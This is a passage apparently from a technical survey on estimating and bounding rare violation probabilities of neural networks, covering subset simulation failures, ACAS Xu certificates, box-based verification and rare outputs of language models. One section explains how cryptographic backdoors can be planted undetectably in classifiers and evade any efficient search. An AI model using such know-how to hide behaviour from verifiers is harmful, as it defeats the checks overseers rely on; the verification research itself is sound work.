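| −0.7 | 6.7% | 5.5% |
| −0.5 | 0.023% | 3.6% |
| −0.3 | 0.011% | 2.3% |
| −0.2 | 0.0072% | 0.13% |
| −0.1 | 0.0048% | 0.0032% |
| 0 | 0.0032% | 0.00003% |

At a level of −0.3, only about one in 200 of the remaining inputs belongs to the group that will produce nearly all the violations. A population of 500 would contain two or three of these inputs and would often lose them all by chance. When that happens, the rest of the population moves towards u₂ = 5, and the estimate is about a hundred times too low.

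In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) ran subset simulation on this problem 10,000 times at each of several population sizes. They used 3.19 × 10⁻⁵, estimated from 10⁸ plain draws, as the true probability. The fifth column below is calculated from the formula for plain sampling with the same number of function evaluations. The last column expresses their root-mean-square error, measured on a logarithmic scale, as a multiplicative factor.

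| Particles | Evaluations per run | Average estimate | Relative error | Relative error of plain sampling | Typical factor of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2,386 | 3.46 × 10⁻⁵ | 407% | 362% | 138 |
| 500 | 4,527 | 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 290% | 263% | 78 |
| 1,000 | 8,428 | 3.21 × 10⁻⁵ | 192% | 193% | 36 |
| 4,000 | 29,347 | 3.26 × 10⁻⁵ | 92% | 103% | 5 |

The averages are close to the true value, but Kanjilal and Bect report that most runs with 500 particles grossly underestimate it. On this problem, subset simulation was also about as imprecise as plain sampling for the same amount of computation.

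Losing a region doesn't always distort the estimate. Breitung also tried the score |u₁u₂| − 15, which has four equally probable violating regions, one in each quadrant. In fifty runs, subset simulation found all four regions nine times, three 29 times, two 11 times and only one once. Breitung expected this to cause underestimates. But when Kanjilal and Bect ran a similar problem 10,000 times, with 12 in place of 15, the average estimate was 1.52 × 10⁻⁶, slightly above the true value of 1.33 × 10⁻⁶. By symmetry, the expected fraction of particles that pass each level is the same in every quadrant, so losing a quadrant doesn't change it. The developer gets a reasonable estimate of p but an incomplete set of violating inputs to examine.

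The choice of score can also make subset simulation miss violations. In another example, the property fails if u₁ > 5 or u₂ < −4, and with the score max(u₁ − 5, −4 − u₂) subset simulation correctly gave about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. Breitung then replaced the second part of the score with a logistic curve that crosses zero at the same point, so the same inputs still violated the property. He reports that the particles now moved towards u₁ = 5 and the estimate fell to 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, about 110 times too low. The formula as printed would instead send the particles towards u₂ = −4, the right place, because its logistic part is the larger of the two at almost all typical inputs. Multiplying the logistic part by 20 does produce the reported failure in most runs.

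The input distribution can also cause the particles to move toward the less common violations. In another example, the score rises faster with u₁ than with u₂, but u₂ has a heavy upper tail that begins at 3.5. Extreme values of u₂ cause several hundred times as many violations as extreme values of u₁. The particles still move toward large values of u₁, because hardly any of the initial draws reach the heavy tail of u₂. A sensor that is usually accurate but occasionally produces a huge error would have this kind of distribution.

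Breitung mainly objects that the output gives the user no sign that the particles have gone the wrong way. More particles would fix each of these examples, but a user who doesn't know the right answer has no reason to add them. He advises using subset simulation only when another method can verify the result. Later, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, attributed the problem to the shape of the input domain or the nature of the score, and a software manual, OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method*, warns users about the counterexamples.

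### Nine disputed certificates for ACAS Xu

Breitung designed these functions to cause problems. For trained networks, the most direct evidence comes from Tit and colleagues, who compared the Last Particle test with a complete verifier. They checked five properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 225 cases in total. The test used two particles, 40 moves per step and p_c = 10⁻⁵⁰. The verifier was ERAN, combined with a mixed-integer solver so that it could in principle settle every case.

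The test certified all 107 cases that ERAN certified. It found violations in 103 of the 112 cases that ERAN declined to certify, and certified the other nine. In the remaining six cases, the solver timed out or reported that its constraints had no solution.

Tit and colleagues attribute the nine disagreements to p_c being too high. They think the nine cases do have violations, but with total probability below 10⁻⁵⁰. As support, they note that ten repeated runs gave identical decisions. This agreement rules out bad luck, because if p were above p_c and the moves worked, the test's error rate of 0.001 would make ten wrong certificates in a row practically impossible. But the runs would also agree if they all missed the same basin.

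The size of the violating set is a better check of their explanation. With five inputs, a box with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ spans 10⁻¹⁰ of each input's range. If each input is scaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 3 × 10⁻⁸ apart over half of the range, and closer than 10⁻¹⁰ only within about 0.001 of zero. A set with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ would therefore usually fit in the gaps between the inputs that the computer can represent.

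The slope of the score gives another check. Suppose a counterexample has score δ > 0, and the score changes by at most K when every input changes by one full range. All inputs within δ/K of the counterexample in each coordinate then violate the property too, so

p ≥ (δ/K)⁵

For p to be below 10⁻⁵⁰, δ must be below 10⁻¹⁰ K. Even with a steep slope of K = 1000, the counterexample's score could be at most 10⁻⁷, below the tolerance of about 10⁻⁶ that mixed-integer solvers usually allow. So either the nine counterexamples are at the edge of numerical error, or p is above p_c and the explanation is wrong.

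Three other explanations are possible, and the choice between them is inference, because the paper doesn't publish the nine counterexamples or their scores.

The particles may have missed an isolated basin. At this p_c the test takes about 280 steps, or 11,000 network runs, so ten repeats on nine cases take about a million runs. A million independent draws from π₀ would still have a 90% chance of missing violating regions of probability 10⁻⁷, which is 10⁴³ times p_c. The two particles explore less than independent draws would, because they make small moves from their starting points. Webb and colleagues used much larger populations on a six-input network and missed none of its 172 violated properties. Although that was a different network, the contrast suggests that two particles are too few.

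The violations could also lie on a boundary with no volume, where the score reaches exactly zero and never exceeds it. Then p really would be zero, and no sampling method could find them. This would be a coincidence in a trained network, and it is hard to believe that it happened in nine of 112 cases.

Finally, the two programs may not have checked quite the same thing. They could differ in rounding, in how they scale the inputs, or in whether they count a tie as a violation. There is some sign of numerical trouble, because the test found violating inputs in four of the five cases where the solver reported no solution. If both programs encoded the same problem, those inputs show that a solution exists, whether the constraints described the network alone or the network together with a violation.

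Of these explanations, a missed basin and a numerical disagreement seem the most likely. Running the networks on ERAN's counterexamples would do much to decide between them. A score clearly above zero would mean the test had missed violations with a probability much higher than 10⁻⁵⁰.

### When scores carry no information

The worst case is a violating region that doesn't affect the scores around it. Suppose the input region consists of 1/p cells of equal probability, one of which violates the property, and nothing indicates which. Outside that cell, the scores are the same as those of a network with no violations, so they can't guide the search to it. As in plain sampling, n independent draws all miss the cell with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A method that never tries the same cell twice misses with probability 1 − np, which is only slightly better when np is small, and no method can do better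 on average over the possible positions of the cell. For p = 10⁻⁹, the earlier calculation limited splitting to about 7 × 10⁷ network runs. With uninformative scores, that many runs would miss the violations at least 93% of the time, however the algorithm chose them.

The usual networks are continuous, so their scores must rise to zero near a violation. The steeper the slope, the closer to the violation this rise can begin. In the five-input example, the violating box spans 1.6% of each range. If the score can change by at most 100 over one full range, then every input within 5% of the full range from that box scores at least −5. These inputs and the box together have probability 2 × 10⁻⁵, about 20,000 times that of the violations. If the score can change ten times as fast, the probability of scoring at least −5 can be as low as 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, and a population of 10⁴ particles would almost never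 start with such an input.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

People can also use cryptography to build networks whose scores give no useful clue. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that trains a classifier for a client and secretly adds a backdoor. Anyone with the secret key can slightly change any input to get whatever output they want. The classifier behaves normally on ordinary inputs.

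One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The altered network treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the output, and otherwise the original network does. Valid signatures are easy to check but hard to produce without the key.

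Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the altered network and the original differ, even if it can read the altered network's full description. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse, exist. Nobody has proved this, but most of modern cryptography relies on it. A splitting run of practical length is an efficient algorithm, so if it had a realistic chance of reaching a backdoored input, it could also be used to forge signatures. The run will therefore almost certainly give the same estimate for the altered network as for the original.

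The backdoor doesn't make the estimate of p wrong. Valid signatures have to be extremely rare, or random guessing would find them, so the backdoor adds almost nothing to the violation probability under π₀. The danger comes from someone who has the key and chooses inputs deliberately, which p isn't meant to measure. A weaker version of the trick would make the estimate wrong. Suppose a network scrambles its input into 30 effectively random bits and violates the property only when all 30 are zero. Then p is 2⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻⁹, and a method that uses only the scores can do little better than plain sampling.

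The same paper describes backdoors that remain hidden even from someone who can inspect all the weights and the training data. They apply to particular networks with one hidden layer, and the proofs assume that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or about hidden patterns in random data are hard. A trainer could use such a backdoor to produce a classifier that no efficient algorithm can tell apart from a robust one, even though every input has a misclassified neighbour. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant obstacle to certifying robustness. Complete verifiers can still exist, because they can take exponentially long.

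An undetectable backdoor doesn't necessarily make a network's violations hard to find. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 paper didn't analyse whether someone without the key could find equally damaging inputs by other means, and report that this is possible for the 2022 paper's lattice-based construction. Splitting might therefore find violations in such a network, even though it couldn't reveal that anyone had planted them.

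Their own construction closes that gap for a class of deep networks. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, the first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses them, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Anyone with the backdoor key can find pairs of different inputs that give almost identical outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm without the key can find pairs whose outputs are nearly as close. The backdoored networks are statistically almost the same as honestly trained ones, so even a test with unlimited computing power would rarely tell them apart.

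Bogdanov and colleagues note that every network of this kind contains such pairs, even if it was trained honestly, and that no efficient algorithm can find them. Some violations can therefore be impossible to find by any practical search even when nobody has hidden them. The result covers one type of architecture and a property of pairs of inputs, so it does not show how often ordinary classifiers and controllers have isolated violations.

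## Searching for missed violations and bounding what remains

Someone who suspects that a run has missed a violating region can search more widely, build a proposal distribution that covers several regions, or divide the input region into boxes and prove what the network does in each. The first two methods may find new violations, but only the proofs give an upper bound on the violation probability that remains undetected.

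### More particles, more starts and attacks

With more particles, the first population is more likely to include an input in the missed basin. In the five-input example of the previous section, the basin has probability 10⁻⁶, so a 95% chance of including such an input requires 3 × 10⁶ particles. With M = 1000 and nine levels, that comes to 2.7 × 10¹⁰ network runs. Plain sampling needs only 3 × 10⁹ runs, a ninth as many, for a 95% chance of hitting a violation, since p is 10⁻⁹.

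Independent restarts use the computation better. The user draws R inputs from π₀ and climbs from each by following the gradient of the score, as an adversarial attack does. If a climb takes 50 steps and each step takes as long as three network runs, 3 × 10⁶ climbs take as long as 4.5 × 10⁸ runs, about a seventh of what plain sampling needs. But if none of the R climbs reaches a violation, the resulting limit on p is no tighter than R plain draws would have given. The rule of three gives 3/R as the 95% upper limit on the total probability of inputs from which a climb would reach a violation. These inputs include every violating input, so the same limit applies to p.

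The same arithmetic applies when every climb ends in a region the user already knows. After a thousand such climbs, other basins could still have a total probability of up to 0.003, and the climbs don't show how much of that probability violates the property. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* that repeated gradient ascent can systematically miss regions or diverge, even on simple problems.

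The starts don't have to come from π₀. In the earlier one-input example with violations above 6 and below −5, a climb reaches −5 only if it starts below −4, and π₀ produces such an input about once in 32,000 draws. If the starts are spread evenly between −8 and 8, a quarter of them reach −5. Covering the region evenly is easy with one input, but with thousands of pixels no feasible number of starts is enough.

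If an attack finds a violation after a splitting run has returned zero, either p is below P_min or the run missed a region where the property fails. Adding the attack's input to the population and running again would make the estimate far too high, as in the rare runs of the five-input example that start with a particle in the basin.

Importance sampling can safely use the input that the attack found, because the weights correct for how the user chose the proposal. In the one-input example, a proposal centred at 6 needed 4 × 10³⁰ draws for a relative error of 10%. Once an attack has found the violations near −5, the user can draw half the inputs from a normal distribution centred there and half from the one centred at 6. By the same variance formula, this mixture needs only about 1,230 draws for the same relative error.

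A common precaution against undiscovered regions is to draw a share λ of the inputs from π₀. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, so the estimate needs at most about 1/λ times as many draws as plain sampling. This limits the variance but does little to prevent a miss. For example, with λ = 0.1 and the rest of the proposal centred at 6, a run of 10,000 draws includes about 1,000 from π₀, and the chance that any of these falls below −5 is 0.03%.

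### Proposals built for several regions

Recent importance-sampling methods are designed to find several regions automatically. Helal and Elvira developed subset adaptive importance sampling, which moves several normal proposals towards violation in stages. At each stage, the method selects the highest-scoring draws from each proposal separately, then pools them to set the next level. A group of draws whose scores rise late, as in Breitung's examples, is therefore less likely to be discarded entirely in favour of a group whose scores rise early.

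*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, by the same two researchers, takes the approach further with a method called FAMIS. It starts from several normal distributions and transforms them all with one shared normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that turns simple random draws into draws from a more complicated distribution whose density can still be computed. The resulting components are q₁, …, q_N, their shares of the mixture are α₁, …, α_N, and the whole mixture is q. Each training round has four steps.

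1. Draw 100 inputs, most of them from q and the rest from a very spread-out Cauchy distribution. The Cauchy share starts at 30% to 50% and falls to between 5% and 15%.
2. Run the system on each input and compute the target, which is π₀(x) times the smoothed violation condition described earlier, raised to the power 1/γ. At first γ is 20, which flattens the target so that several separate regions can keep some weight. It falls to 1 during training.
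3. Weight each input by the target divided by the density it came from, and scale the weights to add up to 1. The new share αₙ is the weighted average of αₙqₙ(x)/q(x), the probability that component n produced x.
4. Change the means, the covariances and the flow by one gradient step that lowers

(1 − β) KL(q ‖ target) + β KL(target ‖ q) − λ × sum over n of JSD(qₙ ‖ q)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ is now the strength of the last term. The first term penalises the mixture for putting probability where the target is small, and the second for putting too little where the target is large. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a component differs from the whole mixture. Subtracting it favours components that differ, so they are less likely to concentrate on the same region. After 700 rounds the mixture is held fixed, and 2,000 new draws from it give an ordinary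 importance-sampling estimate.

Lorek and colleagues also use a mixture of normal distributions. Theirs first climbs through rising levels by refitting to the highest-scoring draws without weights, which gets it to the violating set quickly. A second stage then refits it with proper weights. Their main addition is a safeguard against the infinite variance that arose earlier when the cross-entropy method shrank its proposal too far. For a standard normal π₀ and a normal proposal with variance σ², the variance formula contains π₀(x)²/q(x), which far from the centre behaves like

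exp( −x² + x²/(2σ²) )

This shrinks only if σ² is above ½. Lorek and colleagues prove that an estimate made by sampling from a mixture has finite variance for any violating set if every component's covariance exceeds half that of π₀. They ensure this by building each covariance as half of π₀'s plus an adjustable part.

All the tests with several violating regions that follow have only two inputs. The errors are relative to the true value.

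| Method | Violating regions | p | Error with 2 components | Error with more components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset adaptive importance sampling | 3 | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 21% | 3.3% (6 components) |
| Subset adaptive importance sampling | 4 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 34% | 4.5% (4 components) |
| FAMIS | 2 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4% | 1.0% (4 components) |
| FAMIS | 4 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 2.1% (4 components) |
| Constrained mixture | 2 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | not given | 0.7% (16 components) |

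Lorek and colleagues also ran subset simulation, with a matched number of function evaluations, on the problem in the last row, where the violations fill two small discs on opposite sides of the centre. Subset simulation had a relative error of 145%, about the same as plain sampling with 100,000 draws.

The fourth row shows the effect of using too few components. Each of the four regions holds a quarter of p, so a mixture that covers only two of them would be off by 50%, close to FAMIS's 49% error. Ten times as many draws per round reduced the error only to 38%. A user who doesn't know how many regions exist has to guess high. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) makes this easier by starting with about 20 components and deleting those whose share shrinks to nothing.

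On a high-dimensional problem with 100 to 300 inputs and p near 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, FAMIS had relative errors of 6% to 13%, compared with 23% to 25% for subset simulation, but the violating set was a single convex region. Finite variance doesn't ensure accuracy in high dimension. On a problem with 100 inputs, a flat boundary and p = 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, one variant that Lorek and colleagues tested met their covariance condition and still gave estimates from 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ over 20 runs.

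None of the three papers tests its method on the violating inputs of a neural network. Lorek and colleagues come closest, with the image classifier ResNet-18, but they vary the network's weights rather than its inputs. They add random noise controlled by 62 normal variables and estimate the probability that the network's loss exceeds a threshold, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

These methods also follow rising scores, so, like splitting, they have trouble finding isolated violations. Even if all 70,000 of FAMIS's training draws came from π₀, the chance that at least one would land in a basin of probability 10⁻⁶ would be only about 7%. Lorek and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss regions.

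### Bounds from boxes

Branch and bound, a technique from formal verification, takes the opposite approach. It tries to show that most of the input region contains no violations, and keeps track of the part it can't decide. For a box of inputs, a verifier computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the score that hold for every input in the box. If u < 0, the box contains no violation. If l ≥ 0, every input in it is a violation. Otherwise the box is undecided, and the algorithm splits it and tries again on the smaller boxes, where the limits are usually tighter. At any moment

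P(violating boxes) ≤ p ≤ P(violating boxes) + P(undecided boxes)

and both bounds hold with certainty. The probabilities of the boxes are easy to compute when the inputs are independent. For a uniform π₀ they are volumes, and for a normal π₀ they are products of one-dimensional normal probabilities.

The simplest way to get l and u is interval arithmetic, which computes the range of each unit layer by layer. If x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 2 and 3, then x₁ − x₂ lies between −3 and −1, and a ReLU unit that receives it outputs 0. CROWN, which several current verifiers use, carries linear functions of the inputs through the layers instead of ranges. Its limits are usually tighter because it accounts for how units depend on the same inputs.

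Take two inputs, uniform between 0 and 1, and the score x₁ + x₂ − 1.6. The violating set is a small triangle in one corner, with p = 8%. Dividing the square into equal boxes gives these bounds:

| Boxes | Violating | Undecided | Bounds on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0 | 3 | 0% to 18.8% |
| 8 × 8 | 3 | 7 | 4.7% to 15.6% |
| 16 × 16 | 15 | 13 | 5.9% to 10.9% |

Halving the boxes roughly halves the undecided probability each time. An efficient algorithm splits only the undecided boxes, starting with the most probable, and stops once it can answer the user's question. For example, to show that p is below p_c, it can stop when the upper bound on p falls below p_c.

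PV, a tool by Boetius and colleagues, processes many boxes in parallel. On a set of robustness questions about ACAS Xu networks, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, an earlier tool that also gives guaranteed answers. PV can also compare probabilities, for example to check whether a hiring network accepts people from a disadvantaged group at least 80% as often as others. Such thresholds are far easier to check than p < 10⁻⁹, because PV can settle them while the undecided boxes still hold several per cent of the probability.

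*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) chooses the splits more carefully. Its algorithm takes the undecided box with the highest probability and runs the network on inputs from it, half drawn from π₀ and half uniformly. It keeps mainly the inputs with scores near zero, then fits a regression tree, a model that predicts the score by cutting the box along one input at a time. The cuts tend to follow the boundary between safe and violating inputs, and the pieces become the new boxes. CROWN then checks each piece, so a poor sample can slow the algorithm but can't make the bounds wrong. On benchmarks that include ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller, Li and colleagues report that the algorithm runs up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound.

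Their method assumes normally distributed inputs, which are unbounded, so it starts from a large box that holds, for example, 99.999% of the probability. An upper bound on p has to include the probability outside the box, so with this box it can't fall below 10⁻⁵. For five normal inputs, the box would extend about 4.75 standard deviations each way. Extending it to 6.7 leaves only 10⁻¹⁰ outside, which is small enough for a threshold of 10⁻⁹, but makes the region to check larger.

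### Splitting on units instead of inputs

Splitting the input space into boxes works badly when there are many inputs. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on the network's ReLU units instead. A ReLU unit is linear if the value entering it stays on one side of zero, so the algorithm divides the problem into one branch where that value is negative and one where it isn't. Within each branch the unit needs no approximation, so the linear bounds on the score get tighter. If small changes to an image keep the values entering most units on one side of zero, the algorithm has far fewer units to split than there are pixels.

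Even without splitting, a linear bound can say something useful about thousands of inputs. Suppose the noise is normal and a linear function U(x) is at least as large as the score everywhere. U(X) is then exactly normal. If it has mean −12 and standard deviation 2, then

p ≤ P( U(X) ≥ 0 ) = P( Z ≥ 6 ) = 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰

ACE, described earlier, assumes that the score itself is normal and uses the same formula to make a prediction. Here the formula gives a proven bound, because U is never below the score. For unbounded noise, Wang and Tsiotras compute the linear bounds over a region that the noise falls outside with a small probability δ, so δ must be added to the result to get a guaranteed bound.

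After several splits, each branch has a list of linear conditions, and the algorithm must compute the probability that all of them hold. With many conditions, this usually requires numerical integration. For inputs that aren't normally distributed, Wang and Tsiotras suggest either integration or Monte Carlo sampling. Sampling would make the bound statistical rather than guaranteed.

To choose the next unit to split, BaB-prob computes the probability that the current bounds leave each unit's sign undetermined, since such units make the bounds loose. With enough splits, the method provably confirms any true claim about a ReLU network. The tests covered untrained networks, MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, and benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition. BaB-prob consistently outperformed existing methods on problems with medium to high numbers of inputs.

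### Sampling only where the proof is missing

Box bounds become much more powerful when the user adds plain sampling. Suppose branch and bound has run for a while and found no violating box, and the undecided boxes have total probability β = 10⁻⁴. All violations then lie in the undecided boxes. Let p_B be the probability that an input drawn from π₀, restricted to these boxes, violates the property. Then

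p = β × p_B

To sample p_B, the user picks an undecided box at random in proportion to its probability and draws an input from π₀ within it. If n = 3 × 10⁵ independent draws of this kind produce no violation, the rule of three gives p_B ≤ 3/n = 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence, and therefore

p ≤ 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹

Plain sampling over the whole region needs 3 × 10⁹ draws for the same claim. At 0.003 seconds per run, computation time falls from over a hundred days to 15 minutes plus the time spent on the boxes. In general, the claim requires 3β/p_c clean draws. If some boxes turn out to be violating throughout, the user adds their probability to the bound.

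| Undecided probability β | Clean draws to show p < 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|
| 1 (no boxes decided) | 3 × 10⁹ |
| 10⁻² | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10³ |
| below 10⁻⁹ | none |

By the same formula, proving that a box of probability m is safe saves 3m/p_c draws, which is 3,000 draws for m = 10⁻⁶ but only three for m = 10⁻⁹. Once checking each remaining box would take longer than making the draws it would save, it is faster to stop splitting and sample.

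This bound holds even if the score doesn't guide the search toward violations. A safe box has no violations because the proof covers every input in it, including any that a search would never reach. Inside the undecided boxes, the draws are independent, so the chance of missing a violating region depends only on its probability. If the violating box of the five-input example lies among undecided boxes with β = 10⁻⁴, each draw hits it with probability 10⁻⁵, and 3 × 10⁵ draws have a 5% chance of missing it.

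The method would suit the nine disputed ACAS Xu certificates. If the Last Particle test missed a violating region of probability 10⁻⁷ in one of them, 3 × 10⁵ draws from undecided boxes with β = 10⁻⁴ would contain about 300 violations.

The 95% confidence level depends on two precautions. The user has to fix the boxes and the number of draws beforehand, then draw new samples, excluding any inputs that helped choose the splits. The verifier has to allow for rounding in its own arithmetic, or it may label a box safe when the network, as the computer runs it, violates the property somewhere inside.

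This bound is weak on hard problems, but still valid. For the network from the previous section that scrambles its input into 30 effectively random bits, a verifier could decide hardly any boxes, so β would stay near 1 and the user would need the full 3 × 10⁹ draws. The user can see this in advance from the value of β, whereas a splitting run that misses a region looks the same as a successful one.

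### Why boxes fail on images

The number of boxes is an obstacle in high dimensions. Halving the range of every input once turns one box into 32 for ACAS Xu, but into 2⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image.

A second obstacle is that a box bound must cover the case where all inputs take their worst values together, which random noise almost never produces. Suppose the score is linear, the noise is uniform, and each of d inputs can change the score by up to a in either direction. Together, the inputs can raise the score by da, but its standard deviation is only a√(d/3), so the worst case is √(3d) standard deviations above the average. That is 3.9 standard deviations for five inputs, 48 for an MNIST image, and 96 for a CIFAR-10 image.

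By comparison, an average score six standard deviations below zero already makes p about 10⁻⁹ if the score is roughly normal. The verifier could then prove the whole region safe without splitting it if the network had five inputs, but with 784 inputs it proves nothing, even though p is just as small. Splitting hardly helps. Halving the ranges of 20 pixels produces about a million boxes, and the range of possible scores in each box is only 1.3% narrower. The verifier leaves almost all the probability undecided, so the user still has to rely on plain sampling.

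For normal noise, linear bounds partly solve this problem. If U is at least as large as the score everywhere, all violations lie where U(x) ≥ 0. Drawing inputs from that set is easy in any number of dimensions, because only the component along one direction has a restricted range. If the mean of U(X) is 3.7 standard deviations below zero, the set has probability 10⁻⁴, and 3 × 10⁵ draws from it without a violation again show that p < 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence. Sampling can thus establish the claim when the bound is too loose to prove it alone, but only if the bound is not much looser, and linear bounds tend to loosen with every layer that contains undecided ReLU units. If the mean of U(X) is above zero, the set has probability greater than one half, and sampling from it reduces the number of draws needed by less than a factor of two.

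## Rare outputs of language models

Most of the methods so far rely on inputs that can change by small amounts. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with nothing halfway between one token and another. Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several ways of estimating small probabilities for such inputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

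### Sequences instead of points

The input distribution π₀ produces sequences of a fixed length, with each token drawn independently. The model computes a logit for each of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary and outputs the one with the largest. For a chosen target token t, p is the probability that the model outputs t. The score is a logit margin, as for image classifiers:

s(x) = z_t(x) − max over i ≠ t of z_i(x)

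Only the input is random here, so p differs from the chance that a model gives a harmful answer when someone samples many answers to one fixed prompt.

Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, with sequences of 21 to 34 tokens. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another produces English words in random order, and a third produces fragments of Python code that end with a colon.

The smallest possible change to a sequence is to replace one token, which can change the score a great deal. A sequence of 34 tokens has up to 1.6 million such neighbours, far too many to try one by one. Gradients give a shortcut, because the model first converts each token into a list of 512 numbers, its embedding, and everything after that step is differentiable. If g is the gradient of the target logit with respect to the embedding at one position, then replacing the token there with v should change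 the logit by about

g · (embedding of v − embedding of the current token)

One backward pass therefore gives a prediction for each of the 1.6 million replacements. But a gradient is accurate only for small changes, and the embeddings of two tokens can be far apart, so the predictions are often wrong.

### Two importance samplers

The first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), keeps the positions independent but makes helpful tokens more common. Let πᵢ be the token distribution at position i under π₀, and gᵢ(v) the average predicted contribution of token v at that position to the target logit. The proposal is

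qᵢ(v) ∝ πᵢ(v) exp( gᵢ(v) / T )

where the temperature T controls how far q moves from π₀. This is the discrete counterpart of shifting the mean of a normal distribution. The averages gᵢ should themselves come from inputs drawn from q, so ITGIS builds them up in rounds.

1. Set every gᵢ(v) to zero, which makes q equal to π₀.
2. Draw 256 inputs from q, run the model on them and compute the gradients.
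3. Weight the inputs that produce the target token by π₀/q and record the resulting estimate of p.
4. Update gᵢ to a weighted average of the gradients so far, in which each batch counts 0.9 times as much as the next one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until there are 256 batches, then return the average of their estimates.

The estimate is unbiased, because the draws in a batch never influence the proposal that produced them. But independent positions can't represent interactions between tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Suppose the model then outputs t exactly when they match, and each is one of 1,000 equally likely tokens, so p = 1/1000. For a proposal that draws them independently from q₁ and q₂, the relative variance of one draw is

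(1/1000²) × ( sum over v of 1 / (q₁(v) q₂(v)) ) − 1

By Hölder's inequality, the sum is at least 1000³, so no choice of q₁ and q₂ brings the relative variance below 999, its value under plain sampling.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) drops the independence. Its proposal scores the whole sequence:

q(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp( z_t(x) / T )

MHIS cannot sample from this q directly, so it takes a random walk through the set of sequences. At each step it picks a position at random, computes the gradient there, and draws a replacement token with probability proportional to πᵢ(v) exp(g(v)/T). A Metropolis–Hastings test based on the actual logits then accepts or rejects the new sequence. This replacement step comes from an attack algorithm that searches for prompts.

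The weight π₀/q contains an unknown constant, which Wu and Hilton estimate from the same samples. Substituting their formula for it gives

p̂ = ( sum of e^(−z_t(x)/T) over samples that output t ) / ( sum of e^(−z_t(x)/T) over all samples )

The paper's pseudocode gives the reciprocal of the correct weight, but the text has it right. If every sample produced the target token, the formula would give an estimate of 1, however rare the token is under π₀. The walk therefore has to visit ordinary inputs as well as violating ones, and whether it does depends on the temperature T. Wu and Hilton tuned T for both methods on tokens with p between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, where plain sampling can give the correct probability.

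### Extrapolating from activations

Both samplers have to find inputs that produce the target token. Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to its internal values, and computes how often that distribution would produce the target.

Their main method of this kind is Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD). It uses the last layer's activation, the 512 numbers that the model multiplies by a matrix to get the logits.

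1. Run the model on 65,536 inputs from π₀ and record the activations.
2. Whiten them, which means changing coordinates so that all coordinates have variance 1 and no two are correlated.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that makes t the top token. If activations were normally distributed, this would be the most probable violating one, like the dominating points of importance sampling.
4. Split each activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
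5. Combine every a with every b, and return the share of these 4.3 billion combinations that make t the top token.

The computer can count the combinations that produce t without checking each one. The activations that produce t form a convex set, so for each b the suitable values of a fill a single interval, and sorting the values of a makes the suitable ones quick to count.

The gain depends on how evenly a and b contribute to the output. If a and b are independent standard normal numbers and the model outputs t when their sum is large, QLD needs about p^(−1/2) runs, or 32,000 for p = 10⁻⁹. If b counts twice as much as a, it needs about p^(−5/9) runs, or 100,000. If only a affects the output, the recombination doesn't help, and QLD needs a billion runs, the same as plain sampling.

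QLD also treats a and b as independent, although whitening only makes them uncorrelated. With far more than 65,536 runs, its estimates improved up to a point but stayed worse than the importance samplers' estimates. Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption is what limits QLD.

A simpler baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), fits a normal distribution to the score and estimates the probability from its tail, much as ACE does for images before calibration.

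ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of this work, shows with an example why one might want a method that doesn't search. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. No practical search can find an input with a given hash, but treating the bits as random gives each hash a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. The same reasoning gives p = 2⁻³⁰ for the earlier network with 30 scrambled bits and doesn't require finding a violation.

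### Results on small transformers

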